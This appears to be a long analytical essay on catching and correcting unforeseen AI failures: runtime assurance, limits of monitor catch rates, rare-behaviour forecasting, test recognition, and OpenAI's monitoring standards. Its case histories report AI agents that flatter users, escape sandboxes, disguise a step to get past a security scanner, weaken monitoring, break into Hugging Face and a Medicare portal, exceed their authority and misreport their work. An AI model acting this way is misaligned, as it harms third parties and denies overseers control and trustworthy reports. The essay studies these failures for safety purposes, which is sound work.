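In nearly all these experiments, the investigators knew or suspected there was a fault. The AuditBench agent is told to find a planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy because others had already identified the misbehaviour, a model could grade it, and a set of questions reliably produced it. Chen and colleagues note that their agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Training an agent to accept shutdown, as in Thornley's and Hudson's designs, also starts from a fault people have already named.

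OpenAI's researchers found one fault they weren't looking for. An internal test version of GPT-4o, trained to be helpful without the usual safety training, recommended suicide to users without being asked. Fine-tuning it on harmless text written by people made this worse. Developers therefore can't rely on the repair for emergent misalignment to fix whatever is wrong with a model. They need a test for the fault to know whether their training is reducing it. Resistance to shutdown, which some models showed in the maths-problem experiments, could even obstruct its own repair if nobody noticed it in time.

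Audits have missed serious faults in released models. After its models were involved in cybersecurity incidents in 2026, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It could not identify a single root cause. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

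## Monitoring and stopping a system without forecasting its actions

Audits can miss serious faults, so people also need ways to limit the damage once a system is running. Engineers faced this problem with aircraft and vehicles long before AI agents. One of their solutions is to let a complicated controller act freely until the last moment when a simple, trusted controller could still prevent an accident.

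### Runtime assurance

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then an automatic system took over, levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this incident to introduce the method behind the system. The system had to detect that the aircraft was about to run out of room to recover, but it did not need to predict what the pilot would do.

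In runtime assurance, a primary controller proposes each action. This controller can be a person, a conventional program or a neural network. A monitor allows the action if it is safe, and otherwise a backup controller takes over. In one version, the Simplex architecture, engineers certify only the backup. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates Simplex to about 20 years earlier and notes that it matters more as controllers come to rely on unverified machine learning.

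*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule. At each step, the monitor predicts the state that the primary controller's requested action would lead to one step later. If that state is safe, the action goes ahead unchanged; otherwise, the backup controller's action replaces it. The monitor therefore has to predict the effect of a requested action, but not which action the controller will request next.

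A state can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour, which can't stop in time. A state counts as safe only if the backup could still prevent an accident from there.

### How far away the guard must act

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by 8 m/s every second, and they take hold half a second after the guard triggers them. The car covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 400 / 16 = 25 m. The guard must therefore act when the obstacle is 35 m away, whether the driving software is about to brake, swerve or carry straight on.

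The engineer had to predict how well the brakes would work and how long they would take to respond, but not what the software would do. But the calculation assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the software could still accelerate in that half-second, the engineer would also need a bound on the engine's power. The table shows how the distance changes with this and other assumptions.

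| Situation | Distance at which the guard must act |
|---|---|
| As above | 35 m |
| The software can accelerate at 3 m/s² during the delay | About 39 m |
| The guard measures the distance only every half-second | 45 m |
| The road is wet and the brakes manage only 4 m/s² | 60 m |
| A person has to take over, which takes ten seconds | 225 m |

A wrong prediction about the brakes can cause a crash. If the guard's prediction is based on a dry road but the road is wet, the guard acts at 35 m and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid if the real system differs significantly from it.

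Engineers can assume the worst case instead, but a guard that always allowed 60 m would often interrupt the software unnecessarily on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce these interruptions. It works out the safe region for the current conditions as it runs and can switch between several backup controllers. It kept a mobile robot's path safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a main controller that had learned by imitation. Engineers can allow an unpredictable controller more freedom when they can predict its backup more accurately.

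For many systems, no simple formula describes the safe region. The guard can instead simulate the backup's manoeuvre from the current state and check that it ends somewhere safe. This requires forecasting the backup's manoeuvre, but not the primary controller's behaviour. Hobbs and colleagues note that the forecast can become less accurate as the manoeuvre gets longer. A car's backup can end its manoeuvre by stopping the car, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup might fly in a safe circle instead.

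The main advantage of this method is that the guard doesn't become harder to verify as the primary controller becomes more complex. Engineers can replace the controller without verifying the guard again. But the guard prevents only the harms its designers specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work focused mainly on dangers such as collisions and leaving the drivable area. A guard designed for those dangers could prevent every crash and still let the car drive into a restricted area.

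The 35 m guarantee also holds only if the driving software cannot disable the guard or override the brakes. In a car, engineers can give the guard its own sensor and its own connection to the brakes. An AI agent whose job is to edit software is harder to keep separate from its guard. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring during coding tasks (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*).

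### What a monitor's catch rate assumes

An operator can put a similar guard around a coding agent. A program outside the agent checks each command before it runs, then either allows the command or stops the agent. Stopping is usually a good fallback, but an agent stopped halfway through updating a database may leave the records inconsistent. In that case, the guard also has to restore the earlier version of the database.

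The main difficulty is that nobody has a formula, like the one for braking, that determines whether an edit to a large program is harmful. A simple rule can block every deletion outside the project folder, but for edits like these, developers use monitors that judge each action and are sometimes wrong. More broadly, research on AI control looks for ways to limit the harm a system could do, on the assumption that it is untrustworthy.

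Suppose a company's agents take ten million actions and one in a million is harmful, for a total of ten. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of harmful actions misses 0.5 of these on average and has about a 40 per cent chance of missing at least one.

Now suppose that half of the harmful actions are of a kind nobody tested the monitor on, and that it catches only 20 per cent of those. On average it misses 0.25 of the five familiar actions and 4 of the five unfamiliar ones, or 4.25 in total.

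| Share of harmful actions of an untested kind | Average number missed out of ten |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 4.25 |
| All | 8 |

The developers would still say the monitor catches 95 per cent of harmful behaviour, because it did in testing. Relying on that rate therefore means forecasting that harmful behaviour in use will resemble harmful behaviour in the tests. The operator has to predict roughly what kinds of harm will occur and how often.

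A second monitor with the same weaknesses as the first adds little, like Manheim and Homewood's second reviewer. Even if the two monitors made their mistakes independently, together they would still miss 64 per cent of the unfamiliar actions, and the average number missed would fall only from 4.25 to about 3.2. A bound is more robust, since a backup that the agent can't reach protects against every kind of deletion.

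False alarms also limit what a monitor can do. If this monitor wrongly flagged one harmless action in a thousand, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten real ones. People couldn't investigate all of them carefully, so developers often use a quick first check to choose which actions get a more thorough one.

### Forecasting rates instead of actions

Developers also want to know before release how often a model will misbehave. They usually test it on hundreds or thousands of queries, but people send widely used models billions of queries a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries will probably not appear in a test of 1,000.

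*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, estimates how likely a model is to give a harmful answer to each test query, rather than recording only whether it did. The researchers call this likelihood the query's elicitation probability. A model might refuse a request almost every time but comply once in 10,000 attempts. To avoid sampling many replies, the researchers mostly calculate, word by word, how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful answer.

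They found that the highest elicitation probability among n queries grows in a regular way with n. If p is that probability, −log p shrinks roughly as a power of n. In the invented example below, −log₁₀ p halves with each tenfold increase in queries, from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1.

| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query gets a harmful answer | How testers know |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
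| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test of 1,000 queries would very likely produce no harmful answers, but developers could infer from the trend that one of the next 100,000 queries might get a harmful answer one time in ten. The researchers fit the trend to the ten highest values in the test. They don't predict which query will succeed or what else the model will say.

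The method works fairly well on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When it used 900 queries to forecast the risk over 90,000, 86 per cent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across a wider range of settings, 72 per cent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler statistical method underestimated the risk 72 per cent of the time.

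But like the automated repairs, the method works only on a behaviour that developers have already named. It also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries people send later. Jones and colleagues considered attackers who don't adapt. An attacker who learns from each refusal and rewrites the request would send a different mix of queries.

*Predictable AI* is a broader research programme with a similar aim. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predictable artificial intelligence* that people should predict whether a system's result will be valid, meaning correct or safe, rather than each of its actions. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car only needs to know whether the car will arrive safely.

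"Predictable Artificial Intelligence" describes six hypothetical driving systems that each succeed on 62.5 per cent of journeys. If one of them fails mainly on winding roads, its owner can avoid using it there. If another fails without any pattern, its owner can't tell which journeys to avoid. When failures follow a pattern, a second program could estimate the chance of success for each journey and refuse those below a threshold. Predictability isn't the same as quality, though, since a classifier that always gives the wrong answer is perfectly predictable in the paper's sense.

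Zhou and colleagues go further and call predictability an essential precondition for control, which they define as being able to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour. This seems too strong for the automatic guard, which can stop the car at 35 m without information about which journeys the software handles well. It is more convincing for a human driver who needs ten seconds to take over, because a slower response requires predicting further ahead. At 20 m/s the driver would have to begin taking over 225 m before the obstacle, possibly before it was visible. Zhou and colleagues note that putting a person at the wheel can make things worse if the person can't tell early enough when to step in.

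### Models that recognise tests

Forecasts of this kind become less reliable if a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently. Suppose a model takes some harmful action in one task out of 1,000 in real use, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and never takes the action in those. Testers will measure a rate of one in 10,000. Running more tests will only measure the wrong rate more precisely, and the method of Jones and colleagues would extrapolate from it.

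A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, unlike brakes, which work the same way on a test track as on the road. This is a reason to monitor real use, where people can observe the behaviour they care about. But the monitor's catch rate may also be misleading if developers measured it in tests that the model recognised.

In guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI advised developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds for blocking, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express. Tracking recognition would at least warn developers when to distrust their test results, but it could miss cases and would not reveal the true rate of misbehaviour.

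More realistic tests should also help. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company built new tests from failures during internal use that its earlier tests had missed. It says that tests should match the variety and length of real tasks. Tests based on real failures are likely to be realistic, but they cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

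### OpenAI's monitoring standard

After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a standard for how quickly people should respond to an alarm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes monitoring in several stages. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at each token (roughly a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

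OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system flags concerning activity. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule requires very little prediction because, as with the braking guard, the default is to stop. If the teams are still unsure, they stop the agent without needing to work out what it was trying to do or what it would have done next.

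But the delay is now up to an hour instead of half a second, and it is counted only from when the system flags the activity. An agent that acted every two seconds could take another 1,800 actions in that hour. The standard is therefore adequate only if the agent can't do anything irreversible in the meantime, and someone has to establish that limit beforehand.

OpenAI tries to provide that bound by isolating the models. It requires stronger sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) for work that runs code written by a model. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds that developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access and should not rely on sandboxes alone. Monitoring matters most when the isolation fails, which is also when an hour's delay could do the most damage.

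In August the standard covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol. For Astra, a newer model that might have critical cyberattack capabilities, it covered every use that involved tools. OpenAI estimated that monitoring required about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

By the end of October, OpenAI had added a partial check for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026) reports that an AI reviewer also examines a random 5 per cent of the activity that the first classifiers let through. If the classifiers never flag some new kind of misbehaviour, the chance that the random sample has included at least one case is about even after 14 cases and 95 per cent after 59. Nobody has to predict the new kind, but the reviewer has to recognise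 it as misbehaviour. Like any feedback, this check comes too late for a fault that does irreversible damage the first time.

The reviewer checks the most important training runs and OpenAI's internal coding agents directly, without the first classifiers. It does so at the end of each turn and when an agent summarises its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If an error doubles every ten minutes, the sampling theorems don't settle whether control is possible with checks 30 minutes apart.

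Actual delays can be much shorter than the standard allows. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* (2026) reports that in a real case in September, the monitors flagged a breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. It also describes a simulation of the July attack, in which the new monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped. That is encouraging, but OpenAI built these monitors after the attack, so the simulation can't show how well they would detect a different kind of attack.

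In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a system that can halt further output from a research workload within 35 seconds of a stop order. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project to provide its own off switch. Similarly, the car's guard has its own connection to the brakes. Engineers can measure the 35 seconds in advance, like the half-second for the brakes, without knowing what the model will do.

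### Safety cases

Someone still has to judge whether the monitors, isolation and off switch are good enough together. Other industries do this with a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

For the car, the argument would be that it stops before the obstacle because the guard acts at 35 m, the brakes achieve 8 m/s², the delay is at most half a second, and the software can't interfere with any of this. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer could point out that the braking claim may not hold on wet roads. For the company with ten million agent actions, the argument would have to include the claim that harmful actions in use will resemble those in the tests. Writing this claim down lets someone challenge it before an accident, though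 it doesn't make the claim true.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that several senior managers would review the safety argument, and any one of them could veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, so that pausing it would not depend on the person on call being awake.

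Other recommendations would make unforeseen problems easier to repair. OpenAI suggests keeping records of agents' activity in storage that prevents later edits, so that investigators can trust them. It also wants developers to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output. If such a model had written training data or graded another model's answers, developers could then find the affected work and remove the misaligned model's influence. They wouldn't need to predict which model would be misaligned, but they would need to have kept the records from the start.

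The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", not something it can already produce, and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. Engineers can replace a car's driving software without retesting the brakes, but a developer who switches to a more capable AI model can't assume that the monitor will still catch the same share of harmful actions, since the new model may cause harm in new ways.

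## Records of AI systems that were corrected after unforeseen failures

OpenAI has corrected several AI systems after failures that its tests had missed. It withdrew one ChatGPT update within days, but nobody noticed for almost eight weeks that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. The table compares five cases from 2025 and 2026. In the last one, tests found the fault before release.

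| Case | What went wrong | Who noticed, and how long after it began | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | The model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas | Users and OpenAI, within three days | Replies that people had already read |
| Long-running model, 2026 | It got round restrictions to finish its tasks | OpenAI, after an unknown delay | A result it had posted in public |
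| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Agents broke into another company's systems | Hugging Face within five days, OpenAI after nine | The copying of private data |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An agent broke into a government website | OpenAI after almost eight weeks, the Australian government after twelve | The reading of non-public files |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model exceeded its authority and misreported its work | OpenAI, before release | No known harm outside OpenAI |

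### An update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised almost anything users told it. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's staff had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but none of the tests the company ran before releasing an update measured it. The test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and user data and released the update.

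Those users were poor judges of this fault, because people sometimes rate a reply more highly when it agrees with them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training, so the training had the same weakness as the trial that was supposed to check it. OpenAI's early assessment was that this change and several others, each of which had looked useful by itself, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery.

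By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints from users and growing concern among AI experts and former executives. Late that night, to reduce the problem quickly, OpenAI changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users had the old version back by 29 April, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

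OpenAI was able to replace the new version without knowing why it flattered people. It still had only a tentative explanation when it published its account on 2 May. It needed a copy of the old version and confidence that the old version behaved acceptably, which it had because people had been using it until the week before. It also helped that anyone who chatted with the new model could see the fault. A backdoor like the ones in the laboratory experiments might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

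Restoring the old model could not undo the answers people had already received from the new one. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder, asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, and received them. That user was testing the model, but others may have made similar requests in earnest. OpenAI admitted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a main focus of its safety work.

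OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch. It also concluded that it could not predict every issue and would have to find the subtler ones through real use.

### A long-running model that OpenAI paused

In 2026 OpenAI found some less subtle faults in one of its models when it gave the model to a limited number of its own staff and monitored what happened. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped and reported back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way round it.

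In one test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging service. But the public instructions for the benchmark asked participants to post results on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour finding a gap in it and then posted its result.

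In another case, a security scanner blocked one of the model's steps. The model disguised the step to get it past the scanner and told the user it was doing so. OpenAI pointed out that each action in a sequence like this can look acceptable even when the whole sequence is not. A monitor that judges actions one at a time could therefore have a high catch rate in tests and still miss this kind of failure.

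OpenAI paused access to the model. It had noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this one to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. Then it reran a small set of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity.

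One of those was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill on that machine. It did no damage because it timed out, so "low severity" describes the outcome better than the attempt. The reruns were also an imperfect test, since the model didn't always repeat the misbehaviour.

OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards since then. On 20 July 2026, it concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and that developers should combine tests with limited, monitored use and the ability to pause a model or return to an earlier version.

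That advice is sensible, but the limits on use have to hold. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already read it and were using the method. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one submitted by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The spread did little harm because the model had published a better way to train small language models. Closing the post would have been just as ineffective if the model had published a password. OpenAI's account doesn't date these failures, so how long they went undetected is unknown.

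### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators found that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had deliberately left the new safeguards for long-running models off because it was measuring how good its models were at cyberattacks.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the main events as follows.

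| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart |
| 26 May | An agent gains access to the internet, which OpenAI had not allowed |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices messages and internet access of this kind |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation |
| 8 July | OpenAI finishes rebuilding the affected service, and agents regain internet access the same day |
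| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads staff to start stopping the agents |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

OpenAI brought in outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

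The team that noticed the problem in late May could have shortened the detection delay by six weeks. But the people who dealt with the outage in July didn't know about the messages or what they meant. They closed a known security hole, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. This was a reasonable repair for the fault they thought they had. It would have lasted if the agents had stopped trying when their route was closed, but they found another the day the service came back. The repair failed because nobody had predicted how the agents would respond to it.

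Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several other warnings. One clue was available before the attack. The agents were taking a test of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages during the attack, 93 per cent were among those 198. Someone could have predicted that agents would get stuck on these tasks, and OpenAI had already seen its long-running model break rules when stuck.

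Such clues are much easier to pick out afterwards, though. One of the outside investigators, who studies these risks for a living, titled her essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Hugging Face could tell that AI agents were attacking it, and it contained the attack without knowing which model powered them. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that automated monitoring detected the intrusion and that the company then closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. With the help of AI models and a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, it reconstructed events in hours rather than days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face had to use a model it could run on its own computers, and it advises other companies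 to have one ready.

So the defenders needed logs, replaceable passwords and a way to rebuild their machines, but they didn't need to predict the attacker's next move. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its systems but couldn't switch them off. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a group of research computers. Only OpenAI could stop them at the source, and it didn't yet know that it needed to. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for the revocation of credentials its agents had stolen and heard that they had already been revoked.

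It is hard to say how much the defenders' speed limited the damage. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but they could not determine why so many ended then.

OpenAI already had monitors that might have caught the agents earlier. They covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not this test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the attack. But by Manheim and Homewood's measure, even a good monitor provides no repair where it has no coverage.

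Ordinary safeguards might also have helped. In a test OpenAI built after the attack, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

OpenAI shut down the model that had driven most of the attack and encrypted that model's files, but neither company could undo the copying of data. The agents had obtained some private data and put some of Hugging Face's private test material in a public dataset. Even after a public dataset is deleted, nobody can be sure who downloaded it. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets that its users rely on.

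### An intrusion that nobody noticed for weeks

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI searched its records of billions of agent runs for other misbehaviour. It found that on 18 June, three weeks before the attack, one of its agents had broken into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme.

An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when a Medicare web portal that publishes health statistics denied it access to some information. The agent found a way around the restriction. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent obtained aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

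Emails and messages that the government later released to parliament show how slowly news of the intrusion reached officials. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare 29 days later, on 10 September, using an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the security hole on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

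OpenAI knew about the intrusion for 29 days before the people who could repair the website did. OpenAI could correct its own agents, but only the Australian agency could fix the vulnerability, which other attackers might have found in the meantime. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

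The delay mattered little. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", mainly because the website was separate from the systems that hold patients' details. This separation limited the damage even though nobody had designed it with an AI agent in mind. If the website had held medical records, twelve weeks would have been far too long, and a repair in September could not have made the records private again. The government decided to move the statistics to a better-protected website.

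OpenAI could not have found the intrusion so late without records of what its agents did. It also had to know what to look for, and it started looking because of the attack on Hugging Face.

### A breach that monitors caught in fifteen minutes

By September, OpenAI had extended its monitoring, and detection became much faster. On 20 September, an agent in training that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

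Most of the delay therefore came after the alarm. Two and a half hours is five times the 30 minutes that OpenAI's standard allows staff after an alarm.

OpenAI responded more cautiously than it had in July. It paused training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its sandboxes. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown ways to reach the internet and communicate with one another. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, this time without internet access.

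In July, OpenAI repaired a service and learned from the next escape that the repair was inadequate. It later had agents attack its repairs before it relied on them. OpenAI didn't have to predict which weaknesses these test agents would find, but it had to assume that they would search at least as well as the agents it wanted to contain. That assumption becomes less safe as models become more capable.

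### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

OpenAI also turned the attack on Hugging Face into a test of whether a model exceeds its authority when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases when run without the usual safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, never went beyond its target.

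When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks, the model carried out an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In some runs Astra went ahead after reasoning that the action was out of bounds. The institute tested the model without its standard safeguards and noted that it might have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Even so, Astra did worse than its predecessor on this test despite a perfect score on the one based on Hugging Face, which tested for much the same fault. When a model passes a test built from one failure, developers can't assume they have removed the cause.

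The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed OpenAI's own tests. In late September, OpenAI announced that it would not release the model in October as planned. The model sometimes continued with a task without asking for permission, and it didn't always tell users accurately what it had done. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

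OpenAI had scheduled the release, so it probably hadn't predicted that this version would be worse than the last one. But after the summer's incidents it knew to test whether a model stays within its authority, and this time it acted on the bad results. In April 2025 it had no test for flattery, and it overruled the testers who were uneasy about GPT-4o.

The fault may have come from an attempt to fix another. Mint reports that OpenAI had been trying to make the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also caused problems in the long-running model and in the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

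The correction delayed OpenAI by several weeks. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge how serious the faults were. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original news report did not identify.

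### Failures missing from the record

We can't estimate from these cases what share of unforeseen failures people correct, because the list can't include failures that nobody has noticed. The same list compiled on 1 August 2026 would have left out the Medicare intrusion, although it had happened six weeks earlier. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

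For the same reason, detection delays look shorter than they are. Suppose one failure happens every month, and people discover half of them after a week and the other half after a year. After six months, they will know of about three failures, all of which took a week to find, even though the true average delay is about six months.

All five systems in the table belong to OpenAI, but other companies have had similar failures. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation.

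Most of what the public currently knows about these failures comes from the developer. OpenAI is almost the only source on what its tests missed in GPT-4o, what its long-running model did, and why it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. It has been fairly open about its mistakes, but it chooses what to publish and how to describe it. For example, it judged an attempt to kill every available process to be low severity.

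The attack on Hugging Face is the best documented of the five, since the victim, the developer and outside researchers have all published accounts. OpenAI said in July that its agents had broken in to get the answers to their test. A month later the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Stopping the attack didn't require knowing the motive, but the motive matters for training future models not to repeat it.

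Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked Wijk and colleagues to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the period officially began on 26 June, though nearly all the records they read date from 7 July or later. They did not investigate the warning signs in May or how OpenAI had handled them, so the evidence on those points comes from OpenAI alone.

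OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators state that they disclosed in it any other removals important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

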